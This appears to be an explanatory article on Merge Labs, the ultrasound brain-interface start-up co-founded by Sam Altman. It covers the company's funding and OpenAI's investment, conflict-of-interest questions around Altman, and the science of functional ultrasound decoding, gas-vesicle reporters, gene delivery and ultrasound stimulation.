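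Altman writes in the essay that whole classes of jobs will disappear, and that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use the same system. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it takes the essay's central thesis to be that AI is all upside. Altman does leave out the possibility that AI kills everyone, which was central to his first blog post on the subject ten years before. Mowshowitz suspects that the essay's real message is "don't regulate me".

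Mowshowitz doesn't believe the merge will happen, and he uses chess to explain why. At first humans beat computers, and then computers beat humans, but for a short time a human and a computer together could still beat a computer alone. After that, the human added nothing. Mowshowitz thinks medical diagnosis is going the same way, and that a doctor who overrules the AI may already be making the result worse.

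This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to merge in order to keep up with AI, because the human becomes the weaker half of the team and then a hindrance to it. It is much less of a problem for the version in "The Gentle Singularity", where Altman says only that some people will probably want to plug in. People can want an interface for what it is like to use, just as they still play chess. Altman does not claim there that those who plug in will outperform AI or be any safer than those who don't.

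## From first reports to launch, August 2025 to January 2026

On 12 August 2025, two months after Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", the Financial Times broke the news of Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that would compete with Elon Musk's Neuralink. Gao and Wang's *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink* relays that the company was aiming for a valuation of about $850 million, and that up to $250 million would probably come from OpenAI's venture arm. Altman would be a co-founder, but did not expect to invest his own money or help run the company from day to day. Alex Blania, the head of Worldcoin, an Altman project that scans people's irises to give them a digital ID, would also be a co-founder.

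TMTPOST's *Sam Altman's New Startup to Compete With Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2025) reports that sources told TechCrunch the talks were at an early stage, OpenAI had not committed and the terms could still change. But The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* and CAFE's *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain* treat $850 million as a valuation the company had already reached, when it was still being negotiated.

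Altman said the same month that he would like to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it. This is close to the device he had imagined on Joe Rogan's podcast in 2023, except that the answer would now come from his own company's product. Such a device would only need to read the brain, since the reply could appear on a screen or come through an earphone. The remark also suggests why OpenAI might want to invest, since it would gain if people could consult its chatbot with less effort.

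The first clue to the technology came in October, with a report that Mikhail Shapiro of Caltech had joined Merge Labs. Shapiro is known for finding ways to image and control cells deep in the body without light. In December, Wired reported that the company was a spin-out from Forest Neurotech, Sumner Norman's ultrasound non-profit.

Merge Labs launched on 15 January 2026, and OpenAI announced its investment the same day. The fullest account was Ashlee Vance's article in Core Memory. Vance visited the company's new headquarters and found about two dozen employees and large laboratories.

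### The funding round

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) notes that Bloomberg put the round at $252 million, while a source told TechCrunch it was $250 million. Vance also gives $252 million. The August estimate of the total was therefore almost exactly right.

The early reports differed on who would provide the money. In Gao and Wang's summary, up to $250 million would come from OpenAI's venture arm, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* describes about the same sum as coming from OpenAI's fund and other private investors combined. The launch fits eWeek's version better, since the investors also included the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, head of the video-game company Valve.

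OpenAI has not said how much it invested, and The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* describes the amount as unknown. OpenAI was reportedly the largest of several investors in the round, but its share could have been a third of the money or nearly all of it.

The valuation is also less certain than the size of the round. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* attributes the figure of roughly $850 million to Bloomberg and TechCrunch, and says that OpenAI disclosed no financial terms. (Despite that title, OpenAI describes Altman as a co-founder and does not list him among the investors.) If the $850 million includes the new money, the investors bought about 30% of the company, and if not, about 23%. Either way, the founders and staff would have kept most of the shares.

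This was a seed round, normally the first substantial money a start-up raises and often a few million dollars. Neuralink raised $650 million in 2025 at a valuation of $9 billion, according to CAFE. Investors therefore valued Merge Labs at a little under a tenth as much as Neuralink, though it had nothing comparable to Neuralink's implants, which were already in patients. Vance wrote that most of the technologies involved "do not really exist today in any form" suitable for a mainstream medical device, let alone a consumer one. The investors were presumably paying for the scientists, a small chance of a very large market and perhaps a connection to Altman and OpenAI.

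### The founders and Forest Neurotech

Newspapers had named two founders in August, both entrepreneurs, but by January there were six. Altman, Blania and Sandro Herbig know one another through Tools for Humanity, the company behind World (formerly Worldcoin). Blania runs World, and Altman has been its main backer. The other three, Shapiro, Norman and Tyson Aflalo, are researchers who have worked on brain interfaces for years.

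Blania says the company grew out of conversations with Altman and others about the arrival of AGI. He told Core Memory that people would need a way to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and understand things better, and that he "personally got obsessed" with the idea of a device for this. He, Altman and Herbig then met brain-interface experts and many kinds of neuroscientists, and concluded that no existing approach was on course to produce what they wanted.

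The entrepreneurs decided what the device should do for people before they had a way to build it, while the scientists started with the technology. Norman and Aflalo had spent a couple of years at Forest Neurotech imaging patients' brains with ultrasound chips, and much of their work concerned mental health disorders. They became increasingly convinced that ultrasound could do more. But Forest was a research organisation, and Norman began to think about a start-up that could bring the technology to more people.

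Vance, who wrote the fullest launch report, discloses in it that he introduced Altman to Norman, which gave him a small part in the company's creation. He had also recorded a podcast with Norman, which he calls brilliant, and his headline includes the phrase "an all-star crew". His admiration is a reason to treat his judgement of the founders with caution. But he also reported the awkward facts, including that the necessary gene therapy does not exist and that enough of it for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or far more.

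His account only partly supports Wired's description of Merge Labs as a spin-out. Two of the three scientific founders came from Forest, as did much of their experience with ultrasound. But Vance writes that much of the early technology began in Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech, and that some of its developers there have joined the company. The business founders and the first idea for a consumer device came from neither place. Merge Labs may be better described as a new company that recruited from Forest and Caltech than as Forest under another name.

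Universities and non-profits often let their researchers start companies based on their work, usually in return for shares or licence fees. Neither Vance nor OpenAI mentions any such arrangement with Forest, so it is unclear whether the non-profit will share in any profits from research it paid for.

### The plan at launch

In January the founders confirmed the general method that journalists had described. CAFE had written of a gene therapy that would modify brain cells and an implanted ultrasound device that would detect and alter their activity. The founders said they were starting with ultrasound and with proteins that would make neurons easier for it to detect. They would not say how the proteins would get into the brain, but Vance guessed that it would be by gene therapy. The first devices might sit on the dura, which also fits CAFE's description of an implant. An external device, which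 Altman had been looking for, might come later.

Merge Labs calls itself a research lab. OpenAI describes the lab's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience." The company plans to begin with medical trials in patients who need the technology, as its rivals have done, and eventually to offer it to as many people as possible. Shapiro told Core Memory that the founders were "designing something that we ourselves would want to use."

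Norman said that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", meaning that whatever restores a lost ability today will later give people new ones. That may be true of the hardware, but patients and healthy people have different reasons to accept the risks. A paralysed person might reasonably accept an operation and a permanent change to some brain cells to speak again, but a healthy person who wants quicker access to a chatbot has much less to gain. To reach healthy customers, the company would have to make the procedure far safer and cheaper than it needs to be for its first patients.

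Blania gave no date for any of this and spoke of "a lot of scientific risk".

### OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI explained its investment by pointing to the history of computing. It wrote that progress in interfaces makes progress in computing possible and that technology becomes more powerful and useful whenever people gain "a more direct way to express intent". It presented brain interfaces as the next such step.

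The argument works well for the change from typed commands to the mouse and the touchscreen, which let far more people use computers. But those inventions helped mainly by making it obvious what a person could do, and they also spared people from learning a command language. A brain interface would make computers more direct to use in a different way, by removing the need for hands or voice. People would still have to work out what they wanted, which often takes longer than typing it.

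OpenAI describes two uses for AI in its announcement. AI would speed up research in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design, and it would run the finished interface by working out what each user means and coping with "limited and noisy signals." That phrase fits awkwardly with the announcement's promise of much higher bandwidth. If the signals are limited and noisy, the AI has to fill the gaps by guessing what the person probably means, as the language model does for the ALS patient T15. Good guesses are useful, but they don't increase the amount of information coming from the brain.

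OpenAI promised money and said it would also work with Merge Labs on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools". A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on a broad range of data and then adapt to many tasks. The data here might be protein structures or recordings of brain activity, but OpenAI did not specify. It also did not say who would own the models or control data from people's brains, whether Merge Labs would pay for the help, or whether other brain-interface companies could get the same terms.

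OpenAI's announcement ends by listing the founders, first the three researchers and then "technology entrepreneurs Alex Blania, Sandro Herbig and Sam Altman in a personal capacity." The last phrase means that Altman helped found Merge Labs as an individual, not as OpenAI's chief executive.

### Altman on both sides

Altman has a duty to get OpenAI a good deal, which means paying a low price for its shares in Merge Labs, sharing its tools only if it gets something in return, and considering whether another brain-interface company would make a better partner. As a founder of Merge Labs, he has reason to want a high price, generous help and no competition. These interests conflict even if one of his roles is called personal.

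The most obvious thing Altman could gain is money. The August reports said he would not invest, but he could still have held shares, because founders usually receive them without having to buy them. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's April 2026 examination of his investments, which found that he sits on the board of Merge Labs but holds no equity in it. His board seat roughly matches what eWeek reported before the launch, when it expected him to be chairman with no daily role.

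Arbiterz's *Sam Altman's Private Investments Spark Conflict of Interest Concerns* contradicts the Journal, listing Merge Labs in passing among the start-ups in which Altman's network holds stakes. The Journal's account is more likely to be right because it is more specific and fits the earlier reports.

Even if Altman did own part of Merge Labs, the stake would be small beside his other holdings. At a valuation of $850 million, a tenth of the company would be worth $85 million. World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies betraying Elon Musk* reports that during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the jury a document valuing Altman's stake in the nuclear fusion company Helion at $1.7 billion, twenty times as much. Altman seems unlikely to have started Merge Labs mainly to get richer.

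OpenAI and Merge Labs have not said whether Altman could receive shares later, or whether a fund or relative of his holds any. There is no evidence of either. But the Journal did find an indirect interest of this kind in another company, the rocket maker Stoke Space. Altman had discussed a takeover of Stoke by OpenAI, and his husband had a previously unreported investment in it through the couple's family office.

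Altman could also benefit in ways unrelated to shares. He had wanted a new brain interface for years, and OpenAI's money and models make it more likely that somebody will build one. The investment also helps Blania and Herbig, his partners in World, and gives Neuralink a well-funded competitor while Altman and Musk are fighting in court. These benefits would not appear in a list of his assets or fall under a rule that covered only his shareholdings.

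OpenAI may still have made a good investment. If people ever send their thoughts to a chatbot, OpenAI will want that chatbot to be ChatGPT, and an early stake in the company that makes the device could be worth a great deal. Altman's conflict of interest is a reason to ask who at OpenAI decided to invest and what part he played in the decision.

OpenAI's announcement does not answer either question. It does not mention board approval, a review by directors with no connection to Merge Labs, or Altman recusing himself. The phrase "in a personal capacity" describes his position at Merge Labs and does not cover what he did at OpenAI.

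### What the Helion case adds

OpenAI's board had worried about Altman's investments before. Some of the directors who briefly removed him in November 2023 felt they knew too little about his start-ups to judge how he might gain from the deals he made for OpenAI, according to the Journal. A new board later tightened its policies and set up an audit committee to deal with conflicts of interest, but OpenAI has never published the details. Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and his salary in 2024 was $66,000. Much of his wealth is in other companies, some of which have made deals with OpenAI.

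The Journal's account of Helion shows how such a conflict can work. Altman, a shareholder since 2014, proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, over six times that of its last funding round. Yet Helion was short of cash at the time and behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but he had already pushed for the investment, which made some employees uneasy. Some stayed out of an internal channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

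OpenAI decided not to invest in Helion, which suggests that OpenAI's safeguards had some effect. But it signed an agreement that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Business Today reports that Helion has since mentioned the contract to potential investors. More investment would make Altman's shares in Helion more valuable.

The Helion case shows that a chief executive who stays out of the final vote can still influence it, because the people who report to him know what he wants. It also shows that a business agreement can help a start-up raise money even if the other company doesn't invest. Merge Labs got both an agreement and an investment from OpenAI. But if the Journal is right about his equity, Altman does not get richer when Merge Labs' valuation rises, which makes his conflict of interest considerably milder than it was with Helion.

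### Scrutiny in 2026

Three weeks after the Journal's article, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman on 8 May that it was investigating whether non-profits' money was artificially raising the value of companies in which their executives or directors had an interest. Its chairman, James Comer, asked Altman to provide by 22 May all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on its audit committee. Comer discussed Helion at some length but did not mention Merge Labs.

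The committee's theory only partly fits Merge Labs. OpenAI helped set the company's first valuation by investing in the round that produced it. But the theory also requires an insider who profits from the higher price, and nobody has shown that Altman does.

Comer's letter also notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had just disclosed in court that he held stakes in two start-ups backed by Altman and a percentage of Altman's family fund. If senior colleagues share in Altman's investments, their approval of his deals is a weaker check than an outsider's.

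Brockman's disclosure came during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, in which Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his role in negotiating deals between OpenAI and companies he had invested in, and argued that the deals were conflicts of interest. Musk was not a neutral critic, since he owns Neuralink and a rival AI company. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The claims concerned OpenAI's change from charity to profit, so the verdict does not show that its dealings with Altman's other companies were proper.

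OpenAI's planned stock-market listing may reveal more. By the end of June it had filed confidentially for the listing, which would expose its deals with insiders to closer examination, according to Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. US rules generally make a listed company disclose large transactions in which an executive has a material interest, but an interest that comes only from a seat on the other company's board generally does not count. If Altman has no stake in Merge Labs, OpenAI might be able to go public without explaining how it decided to invest.

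## How Merge Labs' ultrasound interface is meant to work

Merge Labs wants to reach large numbers of neurons without pushing electrodes into brain tissue. At its launch, the company said it would connect with neurons through molecules instead, SiliconANGLE reported. The plan combines functional ultrasound, which maps blood in the brain and already works in animals and a few people, with proteins that would let ultrasound detect the activity of neurons themselves. These proteins are still at an early stage in the laboratory, and most of what the company promises depends on them.

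### From echoes to intentions

An ordinary ultrasound scanner sends sound too high for people to hear into the body and builds a picture from the echoes. Functional ultrasound adds a way to see which parts of the brain are active. Busy neurons use more energy and nearby blood vessels widen to supply it, so a region with more blood than usual has probably just been active. Mineault (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, explains how a scanner detects the extra blood. With decoding software added, the process works roughly like this:

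1. A transducer, a part that both sends and detects sound, sends a flat wave through a whole slice of the brain at once. (A conventional scanner sweeps a narrow beam across the slice, which takes longer.)
2. The wave bounces off anything that differs from its surroundings, including red blood cells. Echoes from deeper tissue take longer to return. A round trip of 10 cm takes about 67 microseconds, so the scanner could send up to 15,000 pulses a second.
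3. Software compares the resulting images. Still tissue looks the same in each, but moving blood cells make the pattern flicker, and the amount of flicker shows how much blood is moving at each point.
4. A decoder that has learned from earlier recordings matches the map of blood to what the person or animal was probably planning.

Mineault compares the third step to filming a river at night. In a long-exposure photograph the water looks smooth, but a fast film shows each point on the surface brightening and dimming. More variation in brightness means choppier water.

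According to Mineault, the ultrasound signal can change by up to 20% when a brain region becomes active, compared with a few percent in functional MRI, which also relies on blood. An ultrasound transducer can also be small enough for a rat to carry on its head, while an MRI scanner needs a huge magnet and a patient who lies still.

### Why the signal is late

Neurons fire within milliseconds, but blood vessels take much longer to respond. The review *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts the delay at one to two seconds. A scanner can produce a new image every 200 to 500 milliseconds, but a faster scanner would not remove the delay, because it comes from the blood flow itself.

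The blood response also blurs events together, so two bursts of firing half a second apart may show up as a single rise in blood volume. The speech decoder used by T15, a patient with ALS, estimates which sound he is attempting every 80 milliseconds. A decoder that relied on blood volume would have great difficulty separating brain activity at such short intervals.

### Decoding what monkeys planned

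Sumner Norman and Mikhail Shapiro, two of Merge Labs' founders, took part in the main animal experiments at Caltech. In *Single-trial decoding of movement intentions using functional ultrasound neuroimaging* (2021), Norman, Maresca and colleagues trained two monkeys to look at the centre of a screen while a target flashed on the left or right. Each monkey had to remember the side for about four seconds and then move its eyes there. In a second task it moved a joystick instead. The researchers had removed a piece of skull and rested the ultrasound transducer on the dura, above a region that helps plan movements.

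Using only images from the waiting period, the decoder correctly predicted the direction of 78.6% of eye movements and 88.5% of hand movements. Guessing would have been right half the time. The predictions became reliably better than guessing about two seconds after the target appeared, roughly as expected given the delay in the blood's response. The team ran the decoder on recordings after the sessions, so the monkeys did not control anything with it.

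In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2023) then let two monkeys control a cursor by planning eye movements. The decoder first learned from 100 correct eye movements by each monkey. After that, the monkey kept its eyes on the centre and only planned the movement, and the cursor went where the decoder guessed the monkey meant to look. If the guess was right, the monkey got a drink. The system took two images a second and needed about 800 milliseconds to process them, on top of the delay before blood flow responds to brain activity.

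The team also tested whether a decoder could start with data from an earlier day. The average results were as follows:

| Task | Guessing | Monkey P | Monkey L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two eye directions, same-day data only: correct | 50% | 75% | 62% |
| Two eye directions, with earlier data: correct | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Eight eye directions, same-day data only: average error | 90° | 45° | 75° |
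| Eight eye directions, with earlier data: average error | 90° | 38° | 71° |
| Two hand directions: correct | 50% | 65% | – |

The eight-direction result was new, but it came mostly from monkey P. In two example sessions, the decoder chose the exact direction for that monkey between 34% and 45% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, and most of its mistakes were only one direction off. Monkey L's results were only slightly better than chance. The figure of over 70% for eight directions in Zhang's review comes from decoding recordings afterwards, and real-time accuracy was much lower.

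The monkey conveyed very little information. A choice among eight options at 45% accuracy conveys a little under half a bit, assuming mistakes fall evenly on the other seven. Griggs and colleagues estimated that starting with earlier data saved 73 trials, or about 25 minutes, in one comparison, so a trial took about 20 seconds. At that rate the monkey conveyed one bit roughly every 40 seconds, less than a hundredth of T15's rate with a cursor. The comparison with T15 is a little unfair, because each trial included waiting periods and the team was not trying to make the monkeys fast.

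The decoders' durability is more impressive. T15 has to recalibrate his cursor every day, but one of the monkeys' decoders worked with data that was 42 days old. Griggs and colleagues did this by aligning the day's image of blood vessels with an old one, which took less than a minute. Starting with old data did not make the decoder significantly more accurate by the end of a session, but it saved the monkeys a lot of training.

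Griggs and colleagues considered their results comparable to those from EEG, which records electrical activity through a cap and needs no hole in the skull, but they expected to improve on them. Their transducer imaged only a single flat slice, and most of that slice contributed nothing to the predictions, so a three-dimensional image of a better-chosen area should contain more useful information. They also used a simple decoder, and suggested that recordings pooled across many days could train larger neural networks. OpenAI's help may matter most here, since Merge Labs plans what SiliconANGLE calls an "AI operating system" for interpreting brain activity.

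### Nature's assessment

Nature examined Merge Labs' approach in February 2026 and, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, judged that the technology will take decades to develop. Because blood flow is an indirect measure of brain activity, the method is slow and, by this account, cannot read a patient's intentions in real time.

The objection is right about anything that has to happen quickly, but "impossible" is too strong, since the monkeys' intentions moved a cursor while the animals were still waiting. Griggs and colleagues drew a similar line, arguing that a slow signal is enough to reveal the goal of a movement but not its path. A patient might be able to choose where a robotic arm should go, and the arm's software would then have to work out how to get there. Steering the arm from moment to moment, or producing speech as fast as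 T15 does, would need a faster signal.

Comparing when neighbouring points in the cortex change may partly get around the delay, because the order of the changes might carry faster information than any single point does. Other researchers who took 100 images a second could follow changes in blood as they spread through the layers of the cortex, at a scale of about 10 milliseconds. Griggs and colleagues found similar patterns in old recordings, but their equipment could not image that fast during a live session.

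Slow signals are less of a problem in medicine, where a depressive episode may last for months. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, ultrasound could be useful for tinnitus, depression, addiction and eating disorders because they involve several brain areas that a single electrode implant would not cover. A device could succeed in treating these conditions without bringing Sam Altman closer to conversing with ChatGPT by thought.

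### Wavelength, bone and the 100-micron figure

Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can see huge areas of the brain, if not all of it, and still "preserves resolution to a hundred microns", or a tenth of a millimetre. A scanner normally can't distinguish details much smaller than the wavelength of its sound. The wavelength is the speed of sound divided by its frequency, and sound travels through soft tissue at about 1,540 metres per second. For a frequency of 15 megahertz (MHz), or 15 million waves per second, and for one of 1 MHz, that gives:

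- 1,540 ÷ 15,000,000 ≈ 0.0001 metres, or 0.1 mm
- 1,540 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0015 metres, or 1.5 mm

The monkey experiments used about 15 MHz and achieved a resolution of 100 microns within the slice, although the slice was about 400 microns thick. At 1 MHz, the smallest visible detail would be 15 times as wide and take up more than 3,000 times the volume.

Higher frequencies fade faster, especially in bone. Zhang's review estimates that the skull blocks about 90% of the signal, but the loss depends heavily on frequency. Suppose that a tenth of the energy gets through the skull at 1 MHz. As a rough rule, each additional megahertz cuts the energy by another factor of ten, so a hundredth would get through at 2 MHz and only one part in a million billion at 15 MHz. The echo would then have to pass back through the skull. A scanner outside an intact skull therefore has to use lower frequencies and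 accept a coarser picture.

This explains why the founders may start with a device on the dura. It would sit beneath the bone, where it could use high frequencies, but would not touch the brain. The hole in the skull need not be large. Griggs and colleagues used a 24 mm hole that they had made for other experiments, but calculated that their transducer would fit through a standard 14 mm surgical hole. They also expected a lower risk of serious infection than with implants that pierce the dura. In earlier work with a monkey, the team had imaged through the dura and the scar tissue above it for two and a half years with little loss of sensitivity. They left the question of how long an implanted transducer would last to future work.

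A device on the dura avoids the bone, but soft tissue also absorbs sound. The loss grows with both frequency and distance, so imaging three times as deep for the same loss requires about a third of the frequency, which makes the image about three times coarser. The monkey images reached a depth of 16 to 20 mm. Ultrasound can image many centimetres into the brain, as Core Memory reports, but only at a lower frequency. By this rule, a device that imaged to a depth of 5 cm would resolve roughly 0.3 mm. Norman's two claims are each reasonable, but it would be hard for a single device to satisfy both. Several devices, each covering a different area, might do better, but they would require more holes in the skull.

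A resolution of 100 microns is also too coarse to pick out single neurons, which T15's electrodes can do. The body of a neuron is typically 10 to 20 microns across, so a 100-micron cube can hold dozens of them.

### Imaging people

Jared Hager, who lost half his skull to emergency surgery after a skateboarding accident, was the first person whose brain researchers imaged through an ultrasound "window" while he was awake and doing tasks. *USC researchers pioneer new brain imaging technique through clear "window"* (Abrams, 2024) describes the study by Claire Rabut, Norman, Shapiro and others. The team tested several materials on rats and chose a thin sheet of a plastic resembling plexiglass. Surgeons then repaired Hager's skull with an implant made of it.

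Hager played the guitar and solved a connect-the-dots puzzle on a screen before the operation, when only skin and connective tissue covered part of his brain, and again afterward. The researchers compared the recordings to see how much the implant reduced the signal quality. "The fidelity of course decreased," said Charles Liu, one of the surgeons, but he judged the signal still good enough to be useful. The study shows that functional ultrasound can pick up brain activity in a person who is awake and doing something, but with only one participant, it can't show how well the method would work in others.

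The more recent *Functional Ultrasound Imaging of Auditory Responses in Comatose Patients* reports responses to sound in three people in a coma, each with part of the skull missing. To see deeper, the team used a frequency of 7.8 MHz, about half that of the monkey experiments, and got a resolution of 300 microns at two images a second. The lower frequency made the smallest visible detail about three times as wide, which is somewhat worse than the doubled wavelength alone would predict.

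An external device would have to work through intact bone. In January 2025, the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* concluded that nobody had yet imaged the adult brain this way in enough detail to help research on brain-computer interfaces, at least without injecting a substance to strengthen the echoes. A year later, Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a method for doing so in *Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull*, which they present as a proof of concept. In *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), the start-up Aleph shows a detailed image of blood vessels that it took through a skull with the help of tiny injected bubbles, but the image doesn't show brain activity. The external interface that Altman wants no longer looks physically impossible, but its signal would be much worse than the one Merge Labs could get from the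 dura.

Forest Neurotech, the non-profit that Norman and Aflalo co-founded, started a safety trial of its own device, Forest 1, in the UK. The trial began in March 2025 and was to include 30 patients, according to BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI*, an entry in an anonymous industry database. A good safety result would not show that the device can decode what a person intends to do, and the trial does not test the proteins that Merge Labs wants to add.

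### Proteins that respond to neurons

Because the delay comes from the blood, Merge Labs needs a signal from the neurons themselves. Norman calls the proteins that would provide it "molecular reporters of neural function". In a common method in animal research, scientists give cells a gene for a fluorescent protein and watch them glow. Shapiro told Core Memory that his laboratory had been developing the ultrasound equivalent. Ultrasound travels through soft tissue much more easily than light, which scatters and can't be seen from deep inside the brain.

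The laboratory's best-known candidates are gas vesicles, air-filled protein shells that some microbes make to float. Each shell is far smaller than a cell. Sound bounces strongly off the boundary between air and the watery inside of a cell, so gas vesicles show up well on ultrasound. Shapiro and his colleagues transferred the genes for making them into other cells, including those of mammals. *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) mentions that Shapiro is known partly for these "acoustic reporter" cells.

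A gas vesicle that always gives the same echo shows where an engineered cell is, but not what the cell is doing. For that, the echo has to change when the neuron fires. One way to achieve this is to use calcium, which rushes into a neuron as it fires. In 2023 Shapiro's laboratory described a modified gas vesicle whose echo becomes stronger when it binds calcium. In a brain interface the sequence would be:

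1. A neuron fires, and calcium flows in.
2. The calcium binds to the modified gas vesicles and makes their shells more flexible.
3. The next ultrasound pulse makes the shells buckle, which changes the echo.
4. The scanner detects the change without waiting for the blood.

This could plausibly cut the delay from seconds to a fraction of a second if the protein also responds quickly. It would still be slower than an electrode, because calcium takes longer to fall than a voltage spike does. The laboratory showed that the sensor worked in mammalian cells by using a drug to trigger the calcium. Detecting the brief, faint signals of ordinary thoughts would be much harder. In the same year, Griggs and colleagues still described acoustic indicators of neural activity as tools that researchers had yet to develop and that might improve functional ultrasound.

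Reporters would also make the signal more selective. Scientists can design a gene to switch on only in a certain type of neuron, so a scanner that can't separate the dozens of neurons in a 100-micron cube might still detect the few relevant ones. Norman hopes the combination will bridge the gap between interfaces that cover the whole brain and ones that are "super-fast, super specific".

Shapiro's laboratory continues to publish on ultrasound in the brain. In December 2026, Caltech's *Illuminating Brain Tumors Using Acoustic Tools* described two of the laboratory's methods for locating and tracking glioblastomas, a deadly kind of brain tumour. This use is less demanding than a brain interface because a tumour stays roughly in place while the doctor looks for it, whereas a thought may last less than a second.

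### Getting the genes into the brain

Neurons need added genes to make gas vesicles. Gene therapies for the brain usually rely on a virus whose own genes scientists have replaced. The virus carries the new DNA into a neuron, which then makes the protein, possibly for years.

Reaching enough neurons is probably the hardest part. An injection into the brain mainly affects the tissue around the needle. A virus in the bloodstream could in principle reach the whole brain, but it would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps out most large particles. Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough.

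The size of the genes makes them even harder to deliver to neurons. A cell needs several genes to build a gas vesicle, and the virus that brain researchers use most often can carry only about 4,700 letters of DNA. If the genes had to be split between two viruses, and each virus independently reached half of the neurons, only a quarter of the neurons would get both.

Merge Labs could start with a single region, such as the motor cortex. A therapy limited to that region might help a paralysed person and would need much less virus. It would be a sensible first trial, but it would give up the advantage the founders claim over electrodes. Norman said that an interface that reaches only one part of the brain "doesn't get you there".

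Cost is another obstacle. Core Memory estimates that making the therapy alone would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, not including the surgery or the device. Insurers might pay that for patients with severe paralysis, but hardly any healthy person could afford it. Manufacturing might become much cheaper over time, but a therapy for the whole brain would also need much larger doses than one for a small area.

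The immune system may also interfere. It can attack the virus, and many people already have antibodies against similar viruses from past infections. It might also attack neurons that make gas vesicles, because the proteins come from microbes and are unfamiliar to the body. Even a successful first dose can leave the patient immune to the virus, so that a second dose does not work. A customer who received an early version of the reporter might therefore be unable to upgrade.

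In their interview with Core Memory, the founders did not address the immune reaction or explain how they would spread the genes. Shapiro responded to general doubts by saying that the approach depends on very recent advances that people would not have thought possible 15 years ago, and that some of the people who made them now work at the company. That is a good reason to think Merge Labs has the right people, but past breakthroughs in making a protein are little evidence that a virus can deliver it to billions of human neurons.

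### Writing with sound

Ultrasound can also change how often neurons fire. In focused ultrasound, many beams meet at one point, and the changing pressure there affects nearby neurons, while the tissue along each beam receives much less energy. The technique can work from outside the head because the sound has to cross the skull only once and can use low frequencies.

Several teams have shown parts of this. Martin, Roberts and colleagues built a helmet with 256 transducer elements and aimed it at a very small region deep in people's brains that helps process vision (*Ultrasound system for precise neuromodulation of human deep brain circuits*). Stimulating that region changed activity in the visual areas near the brain's surface. According to the University of Zurich, researchers in Zurich and New York used a hood with several hundred transducers to stimulate several points in a mouse's brain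 at the same time. The beams interfere to produce the separate points, much as light waves do in a hologram.

Although these methods are precise by the standards of brain stimulation, they are a crude way to send information. The beams can't focus to a point much smaller than their wavelength, and a cube 1.5 mm on each side contains tens of thousands of neurons or more. Focused ultrasound affects all of them together, regardless of their function.

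Sonogenetics could make the effect more selective. Scientists genetically alter chosen cells to respond strongly to ultrasound, while neighbouring cells remain mostly unaffected by the same pulse. The Scientist's *Researchers Use Ultrasound to Control Neurons in Mice* describes how a team at the Salk Institute activated engineered neurons this way in a dish and in living mice. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Nature reported that Merge Labs had hinted at combining focused ultrasound with sonogenetics.

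Rice (2025), in *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms*, argues that a company would need precise genetic targeting, safe and lasting delivery, and ultrasound equipment that works outside the laboratory that invented it. Rice also notes that the genes may become active in the wrong cells and that the response may be slow. Writing to the brain therefore requires delivering a second set of genes, when nobody has solved delivery for the first. Even if delivery were solved, all the engineered cells within the ultrasound focus would respond together, which limits how much detail a device could write.

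Reading and writing at the same time would be even harder, because the device would have to detect faint echoes while sending stronger pulses. Zhang says systems that combine imaging and stimulation are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### Heat and long exposure

Tissue absorbs some of the sound that passes through it and turns it into heat. Stronger or more frequent pulses give a clearer image but warm the tissue more. An implant's electronics also produce heat, and a device on the dura would sit close to the brain.

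Shapiro defends ultrasound as safe by pointing out that doctors use it "all the time to image babies". Those scans usually last minutes, so they are a good reason to expect that short experiments will be safe. But someone who used a consumer brain interface as often as a phone might have it running for hours a day over many years, and Zhang concludes that the safety of such long exposure is still unclear.

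An engineer could reduce the heat by sending fewer pulses, imaging a smaller area or switching the device off between uses. Each would reduce the speed or coverage that Merge Labs hopes to offer. Better reporters would also help, since a stronger echo would allow weaker pulses.

### Merge Labs and its hardware in late 2026

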